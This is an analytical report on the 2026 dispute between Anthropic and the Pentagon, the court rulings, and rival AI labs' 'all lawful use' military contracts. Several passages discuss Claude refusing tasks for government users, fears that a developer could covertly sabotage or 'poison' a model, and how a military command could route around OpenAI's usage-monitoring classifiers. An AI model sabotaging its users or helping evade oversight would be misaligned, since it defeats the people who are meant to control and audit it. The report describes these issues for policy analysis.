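At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized the order to contractors.

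Michael wrote the four-page justification on Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the official letter, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract. Anthropic is the only American company to have received this designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

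The California court found that officials had skipped some of the internal checks on such a decision. Department rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. One statute requires the department to tell congressional committees which milder measures it considered, but Hegseth's six notices did not discuss any. A developer that leaves verification to the government would rely on checks much like these.

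### Two laws and two opposite rulings

Hegseth used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and challenges under one of them go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. So Anthropic filed two cases on March 9.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Possible source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
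| First ruling | For Anthropic, March 26 | For the government, April 8 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the government, 2–1, September 25 |
| Latest known step | Government's appeal still open in October | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. When the company produced evidence that it could not do this, the government's lawyers argued instead that it might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the department tests each new version and decides when to deploy it. She read the statute as covering covert sabotage, which does not include openly insisting on a contract term.

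The Washington court saw more danger in the model itself. Judge Gregory Katsas noted in the majority opinion that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. The department was also unsure that the model would work when needed, after a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

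The wording of the two laws explains part of the split, since "any person" is much broader than "an adversary". But the courts also disagreed about free speech and due process, even though they were applying the same Constitution to largely the same events. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the Washington majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and that Congress's own words describe different threats.

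Anthropic has asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to reconsider the court's ruling. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. It also objects that Hegseth skipped the required notice by citing urgency in a single sentence, and that the company received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist groups do. The case was still open in November, according to Krumins. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

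The cases are about what the department may do to a company that refuses its terms. Neither court decided whether Anthropic's limits were wise or said that the government must accept them, and Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its own AI supplier. If Lin is right, a company that refuses can lose its contract, and if Katsas is right, the department can also keep the company's product out of its contractors' work for the military. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and other developers will presumably take that into account when they negotiate.

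### Moving classified work to other suppliers

On March 5 the department told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about September 1. Lin's March injunction suspended the designation but left the department free to change suppliers by ordinary means. On September 10 Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). It is unclear whether the department met that date.

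Work on Maven, which Palantir supplies, had moved away from Claude months earlier. Michael said its military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He is hardly a neutral judge. But the move shows that the department could replace Claude, even though a senior official had told Axios that doing so quickly would be difficult because other companies were "just behind" in specialized government uses.

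Michael also said that depending on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. That dependence had given Anthropic much of its bargaining power. The company never agreed to drop its two limits, but they now apply to little of the department's classified work. Because the department can attempt the same uses with another model, this should discourage people who wanted the limits to stop those uses, but it is a much smaller loss for people who wanted Anthropic not to take part in them.

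### The case for deferring to the government

The main argument for deferring to the government is that the chain of command, unlike company executives, answers to voters for the use of force. The administration also made this argument for the 2026 memorandum. Hegseth said that the president and the American people should decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

Anthropic accepts that the government gives the orders, but denies that it must supply a tool for every order. The accountability argument is therefore strong against a company that wants to rule on individual missions, but weaker against one that says in advance what it will not sell. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, accepts part of this distinction. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer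 agrees that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a mission-critical supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses".

Judges have their own reasons to defer to the Pentagon. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. In September, the majority treated balancing the risks of new technology as the defense secretary's job.

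Officials also say that the law, internal review and the Pentagon's own guidelines already bind the military. If those guidelines forbid both of the uses Anthropic was worried about, as the Pentagon said, accepting the company's limits should have added few restrictions. Officials can fairly reply that a rule the government can interpret and revise burdens it less than the same promise to a company that might sue or withdraw over its own reading of the terms. But Anthropic is worried because the government can revise the rule.

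#### The comparison with aircraft

People who favor deference often compare AI models to aircraft. The company that builds a bomber does not approve its missions, and no air force would let its pilots ask the manufacturer for permission to take off. This comparison is a good argument against the real-time exceptions that Michael described.

The comparison with aircraft makers is a weaker argument against limits that a company sets in advance. Aircraft makers tell an air force how fast a plane can safely fly and how much it can carry, and a rule against letting an untested language model choose whom to kill is similar. One difference is that a commander can exceed a plane's limits in an emergency and accept the risk, while a contractual ban leaves no such choice.

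The comparison to aircraft is weakest on surveillance. A plane's design determines most of what it can do, so its maker knows roughly what it is helping the military do, but Claude could be used to summarize repair manuals and profile Americans on the same day. Aircraft makers also often send technicians to work with the squadrons that fly their planes, so they may see more of how their product performs than Anthropic sees of Claude Gov.

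Arms exports are another comparison. When the US government sells weapons to other countries, it limits how the buyers may use and store them, and its staff later inspect some of the weapons. The buyers also have elected leaders and chains of command, and they accept both the limits and the inspections. Unlike Anthropic, however, the seller in that case is a government with its own voters.

#### A company that can block a use

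The last argument for deference is that a company is itself a danger if it can block uses of software that soldiers may depend on. The fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off had little basis, and the government stopped relying on it in court. At the May hearing, Katsas set aside the "kill switch" and asked about unpredictability, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, described a "very real prospect of new red lines".

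Swingle's point is harder to dismiss, because a developer that added one more refusal to each new version could gradually gain influence over military policy without ever switching anything off. The department can protect itself to some extent by testing each new version, keeping the old one and buying from several companies. It could also have asked Anthropic to promise in the contract not to add limits. None of these remedies would require Anthropic to give up the two limits it already had.

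### The case for keeping the developer's limits

The first reason to keep a developer's limits is that they forbid some uses that the law allows, as both sides agree. Amodei's main example was surveillance, where AI "fundamentally changes what is possible".

Suppose an agency lawfully buys data on a million Americans, and an analyst needs an hour to study each person's file. Fifty analysts would take about ten years to get through them all, so the agency would look only at people it had some reason to suspect. A model could read every file in days. Lawmakers never had to forbid searching everyone's files, because the cost of labor prevented it. The resulting gap in the law is primarily a reason to change the law, and does not by itself show that a company should fill the gap.

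The second reason is that a contractual limit is harder to change than executive policy, which the White House can rewrite at will, as it did with the 2024 framework. But the Anthropic dispute showed that contractual limits are fragile too. The government could not change the terms alone, so it tried to make Anthropic accept new ones and then switched to other suppliers. The 2026 memorandum's termination rule may now encourage such switches.

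The third is that developers know how their models fail. Anthropic doubted Claude's reliability in weapons, and it told the department that in surveillance work the model might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Two of the judges who ruled against the company had a similar worry. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" and Katsas called it unpredictable. They offered this as a reason to let the department exclude Claude, but it is at least as good a reason to keep such a model from choosing targets by itself.

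A developer's special knowledge of its model may entitle it only to warn its customer, though. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model on prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests, so the testers may come to know more than the company does about how Claude performs in the field. And if a future model passed demanding tests, the argument from reliability would no longer support a ban. A developer that limits use on grounds of reliability should state what evidence would lead it to lift the limit.

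### The UN Guiding Principles and a company's own responsibilities

The fourth reason is that companies have responsibilities of their own, whatever their customers decide. The most widely accepted statement of these is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. John Ruggie, a political scientist, drafted them as the UN secretary-general's special representative. They are not a treaty, and no court enforces them directly.

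Under the principles, states must protect people against abuses, companies must respect human rights, and victims must have access to a remedy. A company's responsibility goes beyond complying with national law and does not depend on whether the state meets its own duties. A developer therefore can't satisfy the principles just by pointing out that a customer's use was legal.

A company may cause a harm, contribute to it, or be directly linked to it through a business relationship, including one with a state. If an agency used Claude to pick out peaceful critics for harassment, Anthropic would at least be linked to the harm through its product. Under the principles, it should then use whatever leverage it had to prevent or reduce the harm. If it had too little, it should try to get more, and if that failed, consider ending the relationship after weighing any harm that leaving would do. A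 usage limit is one kind of leverage, and Amodei's offer to help the department change suppliers resembles the last step.

The principles support Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance more clearly than its limit on autonomous weapons. Privacy is an internationally recognized human right, so the principles clearly cover mass surveillance. In armed conflict, companies are also expected to respect the law of war, but no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, and one that struck only lawful targets would not obviously violate the principles. Nor do the principles oblige a government to accept a supplier's terms, so a defense secretary could agree with every principle and still buy from another company.

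Under the principles, companies should also identify risks to human rights, act on them, track whether the action works and explain publicly how they deal with serious risks. Tracking is very difficult on a classified network. A developer that forbids a use but cannot find out whether it happens has done only part of what companies should do under the principles.

### Setting a limit and checking it

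People on both sides of the dispute often conflate the claim that a developer may set limits on how the government uses its model with the claim that the developer may verify that the government keeps to them.

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought almost entirely over the contract's wording and exceptions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California describes those arguments, but no demand from Anthropic for logs, audits or access to prompts. If the Pentagon had signed a contract with both limits intact, Anthropic would have had no way to check compliance on an air-gapped network.

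The arguments for deference apply differently to setting limits and to auditing use. Accountability and the comparison with aircraft are mainly objections to setting limits, since a cleared auditor who reads last month's logs does not approve or delay any mission. Secrecy is mainly an objection to auditing, because everyone who reads the logs learns secrets, while a written limit reveals nothing about operations. The fear that a company might block a use is an objection to a third power, enforcing limits through the software. In his memo, Michael blurred this distinction by treating restrictive contract terms as an attempt to gain an "operational veto".

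One can therefore believe both that the government should set the limits and that someone outside the agency should check that it follows them. A developer that accepted all lawful uses could ask for evidence that the uses were lawful. Officials would find it harder to call this interference with policy, since the company would be holding them only to their own rules. They could still refuse on grounds of secrecy, but that objection is narrower, and a third party with security clearance might resolve part of it.

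People who want developers to keep their own limits have to explain how developers would enforce them. A contract gives a company a legal claim if the customer breaks it, but the company needs evidence to pursue it. Anthropic risked billions of dollars over two limits when it could not have checked whether the department was following them. The limits may still have been worth defending, because many officials keep promises that nobody checks, and a written ban gives a worried analyst a rule to cite. But they would have depended mostly on the government's good faith, which is also what the department was asking Anthropic to rely on.

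### Leaving the decision to Congress

A third view is that neither the company nor the department should decide how far the state may watch its citizens or let machines kill, and that a contract negotiation is a poor way to settle the question. Senator Mark Warner's call for binding rules fits this view, as does Nguyen and Horowitz's call for a larger role for Congress.

This view keeps much of what is best in the other two. Elected officials would make the decision, as Hegseth wants, and the rules would bind the department whichever model it used. Only Congress can fully address Anthropic's complaint that surveillance law is out of date. Lawmakers know less than developers do about how models fail, but they can call developers to testify.

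Waiting for Congress under existing law means, in practice, accepting the department's position that every lawful use is allowed. Someone could equally argue that developers' limits should stand until Congress replaces them. The choice depends on which mistake would be harder to undo. If a supplier's limit is too strict, the department can buy another model, as it has now done. If a secret surveillance program is too broad, it may run for years before anyone outside the government knows about it, as the NSA's collection of phone records did.

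A statute would also leave open how to verify compliance, since a written rule can be broken for years, as FBI agents did with the rules for Section 702 searches.

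## OpenAI and other contracts for all lawful uses

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on February 27, 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline to accept all lawful uses expired. xAI had signed earlier that week, and Google followed in late April. All three companies accepted the standard that Anthropic refused. But OpenAI says its agreement protects three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company expects to check for itself whether the department respects them.

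### The published clauses

OpenAI has published only a few paragraphs of its agreement with the Defense Department. They let the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The text doesn't identify those protocols. They might include legal reviews and audits, but the published paragraphs give OpenAI no right to see the results.

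The clause on weapons applies only where the government's own rules require human control. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a looser standard than human control, so a department lawyer could decide that a particular weapon falls outside the clause. The clause on high-stakes decisions likewise bars the system from making a decision only if existing rules reserve it for a person, although OpenAI states its red line without that condition.

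For intelligence work, the handling of private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence collection. It must also follow department directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The department already had to obey all of these. The next sentence forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", which a government lawyer could read as allowing any monitoring that those authorities permit. The last clause bars the system's use in domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of troops as police, and other laws allow it.

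Repeating the law in a contract has some value, because an illegal use would also breach the agreement and give OpenAI grounds to end it. But for most of these clauses, OpenAI would first have to show that the government had misread or broken its own rules.

### Which version of the law applies

OpenAI says the agreement refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so any use of its system must comply with them even if the government later loosens them. That would protect the company from the kind of change that ended the 2024 framework.

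The published text supports this claim best on weapons testing. Its requirement for rigorous testing cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated January 25, 2023, so that requirement should survive the rewrite the White House ordered in June. But the ban on directing weapons refers only to "Department policy", with no date, and the text cites the executive order and intelligence directives without version dates. The years in the surveillance statutes' names don't show which version applies either. FISA's name includes 1978, but nobody would read the contract as applying the law as it stood then, before Congress added Section 702 in 2008.

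Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted a national security law expert, calls OpenAI's interpretation highly nonstandard. The opening grant refers simply to "applicable law", and the writers doubt that later clauses automatically override it. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, has replied that the company meant the law at the time of signing. That would help OpenAI in a dispute if the department had understood the words the same way. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in Nolan (2026), *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, says that nothing OpenAI has released would prevent the department from changing its policies. An unpublished clause could still settle the question in OpenAI's favor.

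Even if the old rules still apply, government reviewers might not enforce them. An inspector general auditing a weapon in 2028 would normally use the directive in force that year. To enforce OpenAI's terms, the inspector general would have to know that one supplier's contract still referred to the 2023 version, and check the weapon against both.

### The amendment of March 2

OpenAI's first surveillance terms lasted three days. After widespread criticism, chief executive Sam Altman asked Emil Michael, the under secretary, to rework them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The original terms covered only "private information", so the department would have been free to analyze location, web-browsing or financial records bought from data brokers. Altman told employees that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement.

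The first of the two new sentences bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable laws. The second records the department's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

The amendment goes further than the original clauses because it appears to forbid some things the law allows. Its weakness is the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", which resemble the intent requirement in the 2024 framework. The government often uses the word "incidental" for information about Americans that it collects while pursuing foreigners. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) describes a 2013 Senate hearing at which James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, denied that the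 NSA collected data on millions of Americans, and added "Not wittingly". Documents that Edward Snowden leaked soon showed that the NSA did so routinely.

OpenAI also announced that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that he doubted the contract contains this restriction, because the restriction would keep the model out of urgent intelligence analysis during the war with Iran. (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.) Poulson reports that OpenAI had an active $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command at the time of the announcement. Cyber Command is a military command, so the contract doesn't contradict the announcement, but it has shared a leader with the NSA, so an exclusion that covers only the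 NSA may be hard to police.

The two sides had not signed the new language when Axios reported it. In September, OpenAI said its signed agreement reflects all three red lines, but it has not published the signed text.

### What OpenAI's own checks add

If OpenAI's cloud hosting, classifiers and cleared staff work as the company describes, they would fill several gaps in government oversight. Without waiting for an inspector general to investigate, someone outside the agency would see signs of a forbidden use, judge it against OpenAI's limits as well as the law, and tell at least some people at the company.

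The checks are less independent than an outside audit, though. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. Under one document, dated February 27, OpenAI engineers help government staff set up and use the system, and the company can send them to combatant commands. An engineer whose main job is to make the system useful to a command may be reluctant to report that command. The document's "System Oversight" section might explain who reviews what, but the government blacked out all of it.

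OpenAI's power to correct a breach is also uncertain. The company says it has "full discretion" over its safety systems. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Altman told staff that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make the model do it. But at a meeting the following week, he told them, "You do not get to make operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*.

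These statements are compatible if OpenAI chooses its filters in advance and then stays out of individual missions, but they conflict if a filter blocks a lawful mission that a commander considers essential. The 2026 memorandum bans companies from disabling AI that personnel depend on, and since June this ban has made it harder for OpenAI to insist on such a filter.

Even the terms of a contract can be hard to establish. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's contract that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft, and that the department removed the language after the company rejected it. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI may well be right, but an inspector general who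 wanted to enforce a supplier's limits would also have to start by finding out which version was in force.

### The critics' reading and OpenAI's reply

The main criticism is that OpenAI accepted the government's position and presented it as a set of limits. If a clause forbids only what law or department policy already forbids, the department's lawyers decide what it means, and OpenAI gains little beyond a right to complain. Astral Codex Ten reached roughly this conclusion about the original terms, before the March amendment. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, suggested to The Intercept that either OpenAI knew its red lines were "fake" or it understood the contract differently from the department.

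OpenAI replies that the contract is only one of several safeguards. It argues that the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's, because OpenAI does not rely on usage rules alone. The company also says the department made clear it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, and that the contract now explicitly excludes such surveillance from lawful use.

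The reply's point about layers of protection is its stronger one. A loosely worded limit that someone checks may prevent more misuse than a strict limit that nobody can check, and Anthropic had roughly the latter with Claude Gov. But a classifier needs a definition of what it should detect. If OpenAI and the department disagree about what counts as surveillance, better monitoring will reveal the disagreement sooner but won't resolve it.

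OpenAI argues that keeping its models in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, since those would need a model running on the weapon. Astral Codex Ten responds that a model in the cloud could steer a drone remotely, just as a human pilot can. Remote control would be slower and easier to jam than an onboard model, so cloud hosting probably makes such weapons less practical but not impossible.

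Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, accepted part of the criticism. TechRadar quotes him as saying that the original wording "left legitimate questions unanswered" and that the world should not have to trust AI labs or intelligence agencies for its safety.

### Google and xAI

Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose". Its full terms are classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, so the public knows them mainly from a report in The Information, a technology news outlet. Even less is known about xAI's agreement. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that the company accepted "all lawful use", but xAI did not respond to questions.

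| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | The model "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance | Unknown |
| Autonomous weapons | Ban where existing rules require human control | The model "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | Unknown |
| Safety filters | OpenAI claims full discretion | Google adjusts them at the government's request | Unknown |
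| Company's own checks on classified use | Classifiers and cleared staff | None reported | Unknown |
| Published terms | A few paragraphs | None; press reports quote some phrases | None |

Google's terms look weaker than OpenAI's. Their phrase "should not" expresses only a wish, and *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that experts see no enforceable duty in it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Nolan that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seemed to guarantee that the department would not use the models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. Bullock also noted that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine that guarantee.

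The reported duty to adjust safety filters could matter more, because a Google filter that refused to profile Americans would protect them only until the government asked the company to change it. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how he tried to stop the deal from inside the company.

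The documents that The Intercept obtained include Google and xAI papers with no section on oversight. This is little evidence about the companies' classified work, because the government had not released the contracts for that work by September.

All four of the 2025 prototype agreements, including Anthropic's, set up a two-way exchange of information. The department may brief the companies on its missions and its plans for AI, and the companies forecast the risks of their models. A developer could learn a good deal from these briefings about how the military intends to use its product. But the department decides what to include, and a briefing on its plans would not report a breach.

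Congress has had trouble seeing the terms too, and its committees can't check whether the department has broken contracts they haven't read. On July 6, Senator Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the agreements the department had announced in May with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Oracle and Reflection. Warren complained that the department had given no details of the contracts except that they allow "lawful operational use" on classified systems, and asked for the full text and for any differences between the companies' terms. It is unclear whether the department answered.

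### Whether the companies say they rely on government overseers

None of the three companies appears to have said publicly that it relies on inspectors general or congressional committees to catch forbidden uses. OpenAI comes closest by listing "strong existing protections in U.S. law" as an addition to its own safeguards, but in its account of the agreement, OpenAI does not mention inspectors general or Congress as a check on the department. OpenAI also expects to join a working group in which the department, AI companies and cloud providers will discuss privacy and new AI capabilities. Participants could raise problems there, but OpenAI has not said publicly that the group will review how the military uses a model.

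Google told Axios that it was committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight". Oversight here seems to mean a person supervising the AI, not an auditor supervising the agency. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* reports that Google says it applies oversight to its public-sector work, but one DeepMind researcher told Nolan that colleagues worried about military uses they could not see or verify.

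If Google and xAI have no checks of their own on classified networks, they depend on Congress, inspectors general and the department's lawyers to do any checking. This is true whether or not the companies have said so or considered how well those bodies would do it.

### An example: profiling Americans from purchased data

Suppose an Army command buys phone location and web-browsing records on 200,000 people who live near its bases. It has OpenAI's model write a profile of each person and rate how likely they are to threaten a base. The command isn't an intelligence agency, so the exclusion of agencies like the NSA doesn't apply.

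Department lawyers could well find the program lawful. Jain told Nolan that US law does not currently stop the government from buying large amounts of data from brokers and having AI analyze it, though the result may amount to mass surveillance. A 2018 Supreme Court decision protects some cell phone location data, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's lawyers have approved buying Americans' location records without a warrant, according to The Intercept. Mulligan wrote in March that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to collect or analyze commercial data at scale. The Intercept called this false and cited a declassified 2022 intelligence report that describes the practice. If OpenAI had kept its original terms because it believed the law already forbade such programs, that belief would have been mistaken.

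#### What the contract would do

Under the original terms, the command could argue that records anyone could buy were not "private information". The amendment removes most of that argument because it explicitly mentions commercially acquired data. Writing 200,000 profiles of Americans on purpose looks like deliberate monitoring, and on an ordinary reading the contract forbids writing them.

A government lawyer could still reply that the command was looking for threats and that most of the people in the data were incidental. The lawyer could also argue that the command was not "tracking" or "monitoring" anyone, because it analyzed the records once and did not follow people over time, and that the people were not "identifiable", because the records listed phone numbers without names. Carson doubts that the Pentagon would count building dossiers from commercial data as "surveillance" at all.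 These arguments seem weak for a program this large, but they would be much stronger if an analyst had asked about three people.

#### What the government's overseers would do

The command's lawyer would ask whether the purchase and the analysis were legal, and might never see OpenAI's contract. The Justice Department lawyers and judges who check searches of Section 702 data would have no role, because the records came from a broker. An inspector general could investigate but would need a reason to look, such as a tip, and might regard a broken contract term as a matter for the contracting officer.

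Congressional committees might know that the Army buys data without knowing that a model now reads all of it. Warren asked in her letter whether the department uses AI to analyze commercial data about Americans, which suggests that at least one senator could not find out by other means. If any of these overseers objected, the published terms would not require them or the department to tell OpenAI.

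#### What OpenAI's checks would do

OpenAI's classifiers would have a good chance of detecting the program because of its size. If each profile took one request and a classifier flagged only 1% of the requests, it would raise 2,000 alarms. If the department's other users made a million harmless requests in the same period and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, that would add 1,000 false alarms. But those would be scattered across many users, while the 2,000 real ones would all come from one command.

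The command could avoid most of these checks, even by accident. It might ask the model once to write ordinary software that scores people from location records, then run that software on its own computers. OpenAI's classifier would receive a single programming request, perhaps with no personal data in it. A cleared engineer working with the command might learn the software's purpose, but only if someone mentioned it.

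If OpenAI did find the program, a cleared employee would have to decide that it broke the contract and raise it with managers who were allowed to hear about it. The company could then ask the department to stop and threaten to end the agreement if it refused. The department might answer that the use was lawful and that OpenAI had misread the amendment. It could also move the work to Gemini. If a safety filter in Gemini then blocked the profiles, Google would have to remove the filter, according to Bullock's reading of Google's terms.

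## What developers learned after the Venezuela raid and the Minab school strike

In early 2026 the US military reportedly used Claude in a raid on Venezuela and in the first strikes of a war with Iran. There is no public sign that the government told Anthropic what the model did in either operation.

### The Venezuela raid

On January 3, 2026, US forces bombed several sites in Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president. No Americans died. Cuba and Venezuela both said they had lost dozens of soldiers and security personnel.

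The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the military had used Claude in the Venezuela raid through Palantir, which builds data software for the Defense Department and resells access to Claude. The department declined to comment, according to the Journal's story as republished by To Vima (2026). Although two sources quoted in Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) said the military used Claude during the raid itself, not only to prepare for it, what Claude did remains unknown.

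Claude may have contributed little to the Venezuela raid. Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, reports that officials monitoring the raid had Claude on their screens, but argues that it played no meaningful role in seizing Maduro. Language models usually make up only 10% to 20% of the applications Palantir builds, often to make them easier to use. That suggests Claude's role was small, though a model that only summarizes reports could still misstate an important one.

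Soon after the raid, an Anthropic official discussed it with a senior Palantir executive at one of the companies' regular check-ins. A senior defense official told Albergotti that the executive took this to mean that Anthropic disapproved and reported the conversation to the Pentagon. Another official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked whether Claude was used in the raid, in a way that implied disapproval because "people were shot". Anthropic called the account of the exchange false. It said it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the department or its partners, apart from routine technical matters.

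The record in the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes what appears to be the same conversation. According to the court, the record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law, morality or something else. Emil Michael, the under secretary, did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Nobody disputes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later told the department that the company had no objection.

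Neither side has formally confirmed that the military used Claude in the raid. Michael came close on a podcast in March, when he recalled fearing that the software might fail or refuse "for the next fight like this one". Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* that Michael told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about this fear, and that the department's leaders realized how much they depended on one supplier. The worry contributed to the contract dispute that followed.

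A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with its usage policy. The company couldn't see the prompts, so it must have based that confidence on what others told it or on how much its terms allowed. Those terms permitted intelligence analysis, and human troops carried out the raid. No use described in press reports clearly broke either of Anthropic's two remaining limits.

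Palantir passed Anthropic's question to the Pentagon within weeks, but there is no sign that anyone answered it. A developer that hears about this might reasonably conclude that even asking is risky.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (95.5 WSB, 2026) reports that there is still no complete public list of the dead.

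The evidence that the United States fired the missile is strong. A preliminary military inquiry reached that conclusion by March, according to New York Times reporting in the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). Verified video shows a Tomahawk missile hitting the naval base next to the school, and no other country in the war uses Tomahawks. But the government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, and said in late June, "I don't think it was us." In July he acknowledged that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause.

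#### The reported causes

The school building once belonged to the naval base. By 2016, a fence separated it from the base, and satellite images showed a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labeled the building a military target, and officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs the war, used that data to set the missile's coordinates.

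According to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder, at least one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but nobody saw the note because the military's systems were not connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN report that the software for developing targets also contained alerts about outdated intelligence. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets.

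These accounts are compatible, since one warning could get lost while commanders overrode others. But they come mainly from unnamed people, and the department has not published findings that would confirm them.

#### What Maven and Claude did

The military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining intelligence and planning strikes, to help choose targets. The system grew out of Project Maven, whose contracts the Pentagon's inspector general had audited. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in little more than a month. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites five people who said Israel's military also used Maven.

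Press accounts agree that Claude was used with Maven but differ on what it did. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) describes Claude and other AI tools generating and ranking targets and helping to match weapons to them. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Nobody has publicly established whether Claude processed any information about the school.

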